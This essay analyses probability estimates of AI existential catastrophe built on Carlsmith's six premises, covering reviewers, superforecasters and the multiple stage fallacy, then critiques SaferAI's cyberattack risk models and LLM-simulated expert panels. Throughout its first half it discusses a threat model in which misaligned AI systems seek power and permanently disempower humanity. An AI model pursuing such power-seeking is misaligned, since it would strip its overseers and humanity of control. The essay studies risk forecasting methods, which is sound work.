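Many estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence use the same six premises. These come from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which employed its author. Reviewers, forecasters and essay writers have since assigned their own probabilities to these premises, and their estimates run from far below 1% to more than 77%.

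### Six premises and their product

The report concerns whether AI systems that people no longer control will permanently take power from humanity before 2070. In the report, such a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilization could realistically reach.

Carlsmith calls the systems in question APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people and the world would help those plans. Here, a system is misaligned if flaws in its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

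| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing perhaps $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
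| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number reflects a forecast of AI progress that the report does not argue for. The second allows for the possibility that collections of specialized programs might do most of the work, so that few people need an APS system. The 40% for the third premise reflects doubt about how hard alignment will be and an expectation that testing would reveal many problems before deployment. For the fifth, Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control.

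He describes the result as unstable. Low and high guesses for every premise gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which had changed.

He also calls the 5% a lower bound, because this kind of catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

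### The reviewers

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and a forecaster, gave their own probabilities, and a public table lists them. The last column shows each reviewer's overall estimate, which did not have to equal the product of the other numbers. All figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
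| Anonymous 2 | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
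| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for premises 4–6 together | | | >77 |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3%, below the original 5%. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer thinks someone probably will but expects society to prevent serious failures.

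### The superforecasters

In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to its superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Carlsmith (2023) reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twenty-one people first worked alone, then joined a platform where they could question one another. Other superforecasters added their judgments, and Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final answers in May 2023.

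| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | After discussion, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Harmful failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
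| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would contain it. Part of the gap between their overall estimates comes from the last premise, which he considers largely a question of ethics. He changed his estimate only a little, because the written arguments had not persuaded him much and superforecasters have less of a track record on distant events.

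The last two rows differ because the median answer to each premise can come from a different person. Multiplying the medians gave a figure that was too high in 2022 and too low in 2023, so the product of a group's medians is a poor substitute for its overall estimate.

Some individuals' overall estimates also did not match the product of their answers on the six premises. One superforecaster estimated 15% overall, but their six answers multiply to 0.4%. Another estimated 5%, with a product of 0.007%. They may have misread the conditional questions or had in mind catastrophes that the premises leave out.

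Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the risk directly, without the chain of premises. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200. These imply a risk of about 2.4%, more than double the 1% they reached through the premises. The comparison is only suggestive, because the direct question covers 130 more years and defines the technology differently.

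### Later users

A 2022 essay, written for the FTX Future Fund's contest on AI risk, shows how far the six-premise chain had spread. Its author, a health economist, searched online forums on AI risk for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave a probability for each. The search found eleven models, which were the original report and ten reviews of it.

The economist then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on the same premises. For each question, a program picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean, which small values pull down strongly.

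The low results come from multiplying the answers. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% reduces that to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% leaves it at 1.3%.

The method also assumes that a person's answer to one premise is unrelated to their answers to the others. But among the nine reviewers who gave numbers for all six premises, those who thought alignment would be hard also tended to expect failures to spread. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers gives an average of 11.2%. Drawing each answer from a random reviewer would halve that average to 5.6%, because it breaks the correlation between a reviewer's answers.

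The chain has also shaped work that goes beyond collecting estimates. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to the six premises but notes that the two lists are not identical. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes a larger model that builds on the chain and adds other evidence, such as market interest rates.

### What the spread measures

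The estimates made with the six premises resemble a perturbed-parameter ensemble, with people in place of model runs. Their spread shows how much they disagree about the inputs, but it says little about whether the steps are the right ones. Most of the estimates have a good deal in common:

- **The chain.** Each person estimates the same six steps in the same order.
- **The event.** The estimates cover misaligned AI that seeks power. They leave out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, or in which misaligned systems do harm without seeking power.
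- **The date.** A catastrophe in 2071 does not count.
- **The definitions.** All depend on what counts as an APS system, a strong incentive or a trillion dollars of damage.
- **The period.** Nearly all the numbers date from 2021 to 2023.
- **The recruitment.** Open Philanthropy employed the report's author and paid for most of the superforecasters' work. The economist's survey drew on people already interested in AI risk.

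The period when the estimates were made matters because some premises are dated. In a later online argument about the 80% probability given to the strong-incentives premise, one critic said that companies were already plainly trying to build such systems. Another participant defended the premise's narrow wording but still put the figure at 90–95%. An average of the 2021 and 2022 answers taken today therefore includes judgments that the people who made them may no longer hold.

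How people are selected can raise or lower estimates. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for concern about them. The superforecasters probably were not selected this way, which may partly explain their lower estimates.

Suppose the shared chain of premises leaves out a second route to the same catastrophe, with a probability of 10%. For example, a laboratory might accidentally release a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%, almost three times the original 5%.

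The reviewers could not discover this by re-estimating the six premises, because the second route does not pass through all of them. Including that route would raise their lowest estimate from 0.00002% to 10%, the median from just under 3% to about 12%, and the highest from 77% to only 79%. The highest and lowest estimates, which had differed by a factor of millions, would then differ by a factor of eight.

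The missing structure could also make the chain's estimate too high. In a second essay, from 2023, the economist changed one feature of the model and kept the rest similar. In the new version, a complete solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster can come before an AI catastrophe, and only the first of the three counts. With the same survey answers, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of that probability moved to other disasters, so the total estimated risk did not fall by as much.

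### Where the comparison breaks down

A parameter in a climate model is one number in a program that computes the rest, whereas each probability in the six-premise chain is a person's conclusion about a large part of the future. Two people can put 80% on the fifth premise for unrelated reasons, one because a single system might suddenly become far more capable than its rivals and the other because governments respond badly to warnings. The estimates can therefore reflect different views of how events will unfold, and their spread probably contains more structural disagreement than the spread of a perturbed-parameter ensemble.

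The chain may also leave out less than the warehouse template did. In a reply included in Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith argued that any catastrophe of this kind requires advanced AI, involves more than a trillion dollars of damage and ends in disempowerment, so the chain can miss only routes in which the incentives are weak or alignment is not especially hard. He did not think these routes made up more than half of the total risk. If he is right, 5% through the chain means at most 10% overall, and the second route in the example is too large. But this bound is one person's judgment, and the reviewers' numbers for the six premises can't be used to test it.

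The reviewers' estimates also disagree far more than climate models do. The CMIP3 climate sensitivities differed by about a factor of two, a range narrow enough that someone could mistake the models' agreement for certainty. The reviewers' estimates run from 0.00002% to 77%, too wide a range for that mistake. Shared assumptions mislead more when someone reduces the estimates to one number, such as the superforecasters' 1%, or treats two groups' low estimates as confirming each other.

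Several reviewers also estimated the risk without limiting themselves to the six premises. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Eli Lifland got 30% from the premises and put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%. These gaps are among the most useful figures in the reviews because they give a rough idea of how much risk a reviewer sees outside the six premises.

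Lifland also objected to how the chain frames the problem. He thinks forecasters should look for states of the world from which a good outcome is nearly certain, as a board-game player looks for winning positions. They would then ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no company or government able to deploy a dangerous system will do so. Asking whether certain systems will cause a catastrophe makes it easy to forget how many actors would have to be careful. Carlsmith agreed that the report could make the need for such a state clearer, but thought that a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many unrelated risks, such as the misuse of aligned AI.

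### The multiple stage fallacy

The most common criticism of the chain is that multiplying many steps produces answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple stage fallacy. He cited the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving Trump an even chance at each stage put his chance of winning at about 2%, but he won the nomination.

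Carlsmith's report lists three ways the error can arise. People may fail to update on the earlier steps when they estimate later ones. They may avoid very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the final estimate. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the steps is false.

As an example of the first, suppose a bag holds six coins, either all gold or all silver with equal probability. The chance that all six are gold is 1/2. Someone who gives each coin an even chance of being gold, regardless of the coins already drawn, gets 1/64.

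The premises could be linked in a similar way. If misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, society has failed to prevent a serious problem that it had every reason to avoid, which makes it more likely to fail at the next step too. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect a stronger link of this kind.

Reluctance to assign high probabilities greatly lowers an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of six premises. Someone who believes a catastrophe is 90% likely has to give each premise an average of about 98%, which can look overconfident. If they give each premise 90% instead, the product is 53%.

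Soares argued that this effect could explain most of the original estimate. Someone trying to seem reasonably uncertain gives each step a probability near 1/2, which multiplies out to about 1.6% over six steps and 12.5% over three. The published 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two. His own estimate was 77% using three premises and 69% using quick answers to all six, and he thought both were too low.

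Carlsmith's main reply was that some events require many conditions to hold. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning during a shark attack is tiny, and it would be a mistake to raise the estimate just because the story has several parts. Merging the steps can hide how much a prediction requires. He also thought that the difficulty of alignment had little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond, so he saw less reason to expect strong links between those premises.

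Carlsmith's report also tried a shorter version of the argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was 4.6%, almost the same as with six premises. This is only weak evidence that the six-step structure didn't determine his estimate, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. The reviewers' answers are better evidence, since their products for the same six steps included both 44% and 0.00002%.

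Other defenders of the method point out that the multiplication itself is valid. Some forecasters break questions into steps because people often overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The criticism is therefore strongest against particular numbers and against steps that are not necessary. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the product of their step probabilities differed from the probability they would have given without the steps, which is a sensible check for anyone who uses the method.

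### Other forms of the argument

Soares thought the deeper problem was that the original chain made catastrophe depend on six things all going wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. He sketched the reverse, in which survival needs three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He chose these numbers to show what a cautious person might write down, and did not endorse them.

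The same caution therefore produces a low risk estimate in one form and a high one in the other. If three conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, the probability of catastrophe is 12.5% when catastrophe requires all three and 87.5% when survival requires all three. If the economist's sampling method calculated survival as the product instead, one low answer would be enough to make catastrophe likely, and most of the simulated results would show a high risk.

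Carlsmith objected that survival does not strictly require all three conditions, since humanity might survive even if AI arrives within 20 years. His critics make the same objection to his six premises, that not all of them are necessary. Experts who discussed the model in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* agreed that the original chain is biased towards optimism, but they wanted to balance it with the pessimistic form rather than replace it.

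*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. The steps differ from the six premises, but the form is the same, with survival as the default.

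Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses this model to argue that "linear" models of risk have limits. Because the layers of protection are related, someone with no reason to favour any possibility should put the chance of catastrophe higher than it first seems. For example, if each of the four layers has an even chance of failing and the failures are independent, the risk is 1/16, or about 6%. If two layers always fail together, the risk is 1/8, or 12.5%.

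Estimates from the six premises and from the four survival stories could therefore agree because they use the same form. It would be stronger evidence if either agreed with an estimate that starts from what survival requires, since a cautious forecaster's habits push that kind of estimate in the opposite direction.

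## Are nine cyber risk models built on one template nine separate estimates?

People who use Carlsmith's six premises give different probabilities for the same event, but a template can also cover several events. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how much AI adds to the damage from each. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk, led the study and released it in December.

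### One template, nine kinds of attack

Each model calculates the yearly economic damage from one kind of attack as

number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

Suppose ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is 10 × 200 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $20 million a year. If AI raised every factor by half, the damage would be about five times as large, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

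Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's probability of success by splitting the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, such as initial access and exfiltration. They include a category only if failing at it would end the attack, and they treat each step as either a success or a failure. They then multiply the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success in the previous step.

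The table lists the nine scenarios. The last column compares the damage estimate for attackers who use the best AI of late 2025 with the estimate for attackers who use no AI.

| Kind of attack | Attackers, from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (leading states) | Target | Who estimated AI's effect | Damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Data-rich organizations | Language model | Higher |
| Data breach | 2 | Data-rich organizations | Language model | Higher |
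| Selling stolen access | 2 | Data-rich organizations | Language model | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Data-rich organizations | Language model | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Small firms | Nine human experts | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large firms | Language model | Lower |
| Infrastructure sabotage | 4 | Small sites | Language model | Higher |
| Infrastructure sabotage | 4 | Large sites | Language model | Higher |
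| Espionage | 5 | Government and defence | Language model | Lower |

All nine models represent AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues tied each factor to one of the benchmarks and picked five of its tasks, from easy to hard. They asked what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, so even the phishing estimates are extrapolations from technical tasks.

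### Where the numbers came from

The baseline figures, for attackers without useful AI, came from past incidents, government agencies and security companies. One specialist reviewed each baseline model.

To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each. Every expert therefore had to supply 50 best guesses, each with a highest and lowest plausible value. After a first round, they discussed their answers and estimated again. According to SaferAI's later post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

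For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had one large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate experts and supply estimates, using descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all the resulting figures for implausible values.

The simulated experts and the human experts both estimated the small-firm ransomware scenario, so their figures can be compared. The LLM probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The LLM estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher than the LLM estimates, in some cases more than ten times as high.

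A gap of that size can come from moderate differences in the factors. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage are each 55% lower, their product is 91% lower, because 0.45³ is about 0.09.

The LLM-simulated experts also varied less than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suspect that the five descriptions were too similar to produce different opinions, though the simulated experts may have agreed for good reasons. The human estimates became more heavy-tailed as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems that nobody has seen. The LLM estimates showed no such clear pattern.

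If the human panel was closer to the truth and the same gap exists in the other scenarios, all eight LLM-based estimates are too low. But nine volunteers are not a reliable standard either. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that two human panels in an earlier exercise gave estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average for the same questions about AI and malware.

### Nine events and one total

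Climate models all simulate the same planet, so if one gives a climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C and another 5.2 °C, at least one of them is wrong. The nine cyber models describe different events, so phishing could cost $1 billion a year and espionage $3 billion without either estimate being wrong. The spread among the nine estimates therefore doesn't measure uncertainty, and averaging them would make little sense. It would also make little sense to give a scenario less weight because it resembles another, since ransomware against large firms does damage whether or not someone has also modelled ransomware against small ones.

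It is natural to add damage estimates for different events, and a shared error then makes the total more uncertain. Suppose each of the nine scenarios has an estimated damage of $100 million, with a standard deviation of $50 million, or 50%. The total is $900 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is $50 million × √9, or $150 million. If the errors are fully shared, all nine estimates are off by the same amount in the same direction, and the standard deviation of the total is 9 × $50 million, or $450 million. For a correlation of ρ between the errors, the standard deviation as a share of the total is 50% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/9), the same formula as for the average of several climate models.

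| Correlation between the scenarios' errors | Uncertainty of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 50% |

Assuming independence when the correlation is 0.5 understates the uncertainty of the total by more than half. Even with 100 scenarios, the true uncertainty would only fall from 37% to 36%.

Errors cancel less when the scenarios are unequal in size. If one scenario accounts for half the total and the other eight share the rest equally, the uncertainty in the total is 27% with independent errors and 40% with an error correlation of 0.5.

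Nobody has measured the correlation among SaferAI's models, but several of their assumptions, if wrong, would push all or most of the estimates in the same direction.

| Assumption | Likely effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Defenders don't adapt as attackers adopt AI | Estimates too high |
| Attackers get full use of the AI despite its safeguards | Estimates too high |
| AI creates no entirely new kinds of attack | Estimates too low |
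| An attack follows one path and fails if any step fails | Estimates too low |
| Two benchmarks capture how useful AI is to attackers | Either |
| One language model can stand in for experts (eight scenarios) | Either |

Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. If better defences halved the chance of success everywhere, all nine estimates and their total would be twice as high as they should be.

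The nine events also overlap a little. In the scenario about selling stolen access, most of the damage happens when a buyer uses the access in a ransomware attack. Adding this scenario to the ransomware scenarios might count some damage twice, and an error in the assumed cost of ransomware would affect all of these estimates. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the nine add up to global cyber risk, and they say covering more of it would take many more models.

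### What the sampling protects against

Murray and colleagues combine the factors by simulation. In each of many runs, a program draws a value for each factor from the ranges one expert gave and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves the link between that expert's answers. The economist's survey about Carlsmith's premises lost that link by drawing each answer from a randomly chosen respondent.

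Sampling one expert at a time preserves one kind of dependence within a scenario, but it can't create disagreement where the experts agree. In eight scenarios every draw comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an error that affects all its answers will remain no matter how the program samples them.

The simulation also treats the factors themselves as independent, which *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* calls a limiting assumption. Attackers would presumably make more attempts if an attack became more profitable, for example, and victims with large losses would spend more on defence. A companion to the cyber study, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), points out that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

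A commenter on the post argued that the bigger problem is the form of the model. If experts agree on each narrow question but still disagree about the total damage, they must disagree with how the organizers combined the answers, and reporting only the narrow answers would hide most of the uncertainty. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts who estimate the total directly may each have a different scenario in mind, and that narrow questions keep them talking about the same one. Both points seem right to me. Narrow questions make it clearer what the experts disagree about, but only within a structure that SaferAI chose.

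### How much is "seven of nine" worth?

Estimated damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. If each result were an independent coin toss, seven or more would come out higher about 9% of the time, so the count would be only modest evidence that AI helps attackers even if the models were unrelated.

SaferAI's choice of scenarios weakens the evidence further. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A language model then estimated the effect in eight of them, using prompts that described how capable the AI was. Most of the results could therefore be expected to show an increase.

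In the calculation about a shared flaw among climate models, a single dissenting model was valuable because it ruled out a flaw that made every model agree. The two exceptions here, espionage and ransomware against large firms, don't help much in ruling out a shared flaw. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might slow down or mislead these attackers, but part of the decrease came from how the LLM described its uncertainty.

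For quantities, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution whose mean is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 200. The mean is (10 + 80 + 200) / 6, or about 48. If the LLM then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 22, with a range of only 15 to 35, the mean falls to 23, less than half the baseline mean, even though the most likely value rose. Murray and colleagues found that the LLM's ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. This may also have lowered some of the seven estimates that still came out higher.

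I would treat the nine results as roughly one human panel's opinion about ransomware plus one language model's opinion about everything else. AI may well help attackers in all nine scenarios, but these results are much weaker evidence of that than nine independent estimates would be.

Comparisons between scenarios should be more reliable than the totals, because an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. Murray and colleagues recommend using these comparisons to set priorities and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also discuss the study's limitations at length, including most of the assumptions in the table above.

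Even the comparisons need care, because the LLM's error varied by type of estimate. Its estimates were close to the human panel's for probabilities but lower for quantities, so it may understate AI's effect most in scenarios where AI brings in more attackers or larger losses. The study found that attempts per actor was not the main source of added risk in any scenario. This could be true, or it could partly reflect the LLM's low estimates of quantities.

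### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Using several language models instead of one would help only to the extent that their errors differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. The models agreed 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, compared with 13%.

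Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, much as climate models with a common ancestor do. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

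A majority vote among such models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

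Forecasting is closer to what SaferAI asked its LLM to do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77.

That figure exaggerates the problem, because it would be high even for forecasters whose probabilities were exactly right. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give a 70% chance to each of many events. Both are off by 30 points whenever an event happens and by 70 whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The models are also old now.

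Combining forecasts from newer models can still improve accuracy. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 language models and trained simple programs to combine them. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, the trained combinations outperformed each individual model. The models' errors must therefore have differed enough for combining the forecasts to help.

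Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best combination used four different models. The hardest to replace was xAI's Grok 4. It ranked only third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference, because each could largely replace the other. The test had only 113 questions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

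Douven's programs used 160 questions with known answers to learn how to weight the models. There are no such answers for the number of criminal groups that would use a future AI, so SaferAI could not fit weights in the same way.

### Rerunning the ransomware panel

Lorenz and Fritz put SaferAI's ransomware questions to two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, each playing five experts. The LLM panels came close to the human medians on most probabilities. In separate tests, they also predicted how well AI systems would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with errors of about 5 percentage points. These results suggest that language models can be useful estimators, but leave open how many separate opinions they provide.

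Changing the expert description affected the answers less than changing the model did. In the first round, answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between descriptions given to the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same description. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap between descriptions shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five descriptions on one model are therefore more like a perturbed-parameter ensemble than like five different models, and close agreement among their answers is weak evidence that the answers are right.

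The largest differences were in the quantities. For the most capable AI that the panels considered, the median estimates were:

| Panel | Number of actors | Attempts per actor per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | about 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | about 157,500 |

The two language models' estimates differ by a factor of about 19, though products of medians are only rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the human experts in SaferAI's study, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave far higher ones here, so language models are not always cautious about quantities. With a different model, all eight of SaferAI's LLM-based scenarios might have shown much more added risk.

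The rerun also uncovered a shared mistake. According to the question sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the $550,000, but in each panel four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts had used the right figure. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started close to $550,000.

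In the original run, the discussion round made the error worse for one panel. The only Claude Opus 4.1 expert that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others' estimates were much lower. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its answer and pointed out that the others seemed to be answering a different question.

$165,000 is 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues reported between LLM and human estimates of quantities. The match may be a coincidence, since they used a different model. But the example shows how one ambiguous line in a briefing could produce a gap that large in a panel that appears to agree.

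### Other uses of the template

SaferAI designed the template for reuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) intend the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI as well as cyberattacks. In the later post, SaferAI reported that it was applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its researchers said in the comments that they were taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

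Regulation may encourage others to adopt the same template. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), written partly by SaferAI staff and informed by a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. It compares SaferAI's template with another proposal, which uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds. If developers all choose whichever method is published in the most detail, their risk estimates will share the same structural assumptions, and a regulator could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

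Other forms are possible even within cybersecurity. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), splits risk into what attackers are able to do, whether they are willing to do it, and the resulting damage. Its model draws on past outbreaks and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts. It treats willingness as a separate factor, whereas SaferAI's template includes it in the number of actors and attempts. The results can't be compared directly with SaferAI's because the model covers an event that isn't among SaferAI's nine.

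*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes applying SaferAI's approach to biological risk by multiplying estimates of AI's effect on each stage of an attack. It notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological attacks would have to reason mostly about events that have never happened. SaferAI could check its cyber models against incident data, though it has not yet done so. An error shared by a set of biological models would be much harder to find with such a check.

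## How can AI risk modellers find and reduce shared assumptions?

Climate scientists find shared errors mainly by comparing models with observations, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. AI risk modellers can still use some climate science tools that need no observations, and they can apply others to smaller events that happen often.

### Which climate tools carry over

Pennell and Reichler could estimate error correlations because they knew each climate model's error at every point on a map. The error in an estimate of catastrophe by 2070 won't be known until 2070, and that single error won't be enough to estimate a correlation. Performance weights and tests on held-back data also require known outcomes. A forecaster's record on settled questions is a possible substitute, though a weak one for events decades away.

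Cyberattacks are common enough for modellers to test their predictions against them. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before studies measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. One of their ransomware models also predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI solves nearly all the tasks in BountyBench, and they expect security companies could detect that rise. If it doesn't come, that would count against this model and cast some doubt on the others built on its template. The test is imperfect because AI abilities and attack trends are both changing fast and are hard to link. Biological attacks have been scarce recently, which rules out very high estimates of present risk but doesn't help modellers choose between models that predict few attacks for different reasons.

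The perfect-model test partly applies to AI risk models. An analyst could simulate thousands of warehouses that lose stock to both floods and burst pipes, then check how much of the risk the three-step flood template recovers. It would recover about 2 of the 5 percentage points of risk. This test shows how much a known omission matters, but it can't reveal one nobody has thought of.

Comparing outputs is a poor way to find related models, because a risk estimate is often a single number and people can reach the same number for unrelated reasons, as two of Carlsmith's reviewers did. Minimax regret needs no weights, but it requires several credible models of the same decision. Tracing models' lineage through documents carries over best to AI risk, since people who publish risk estimates usually describe their steps, their evidence and who did the work.

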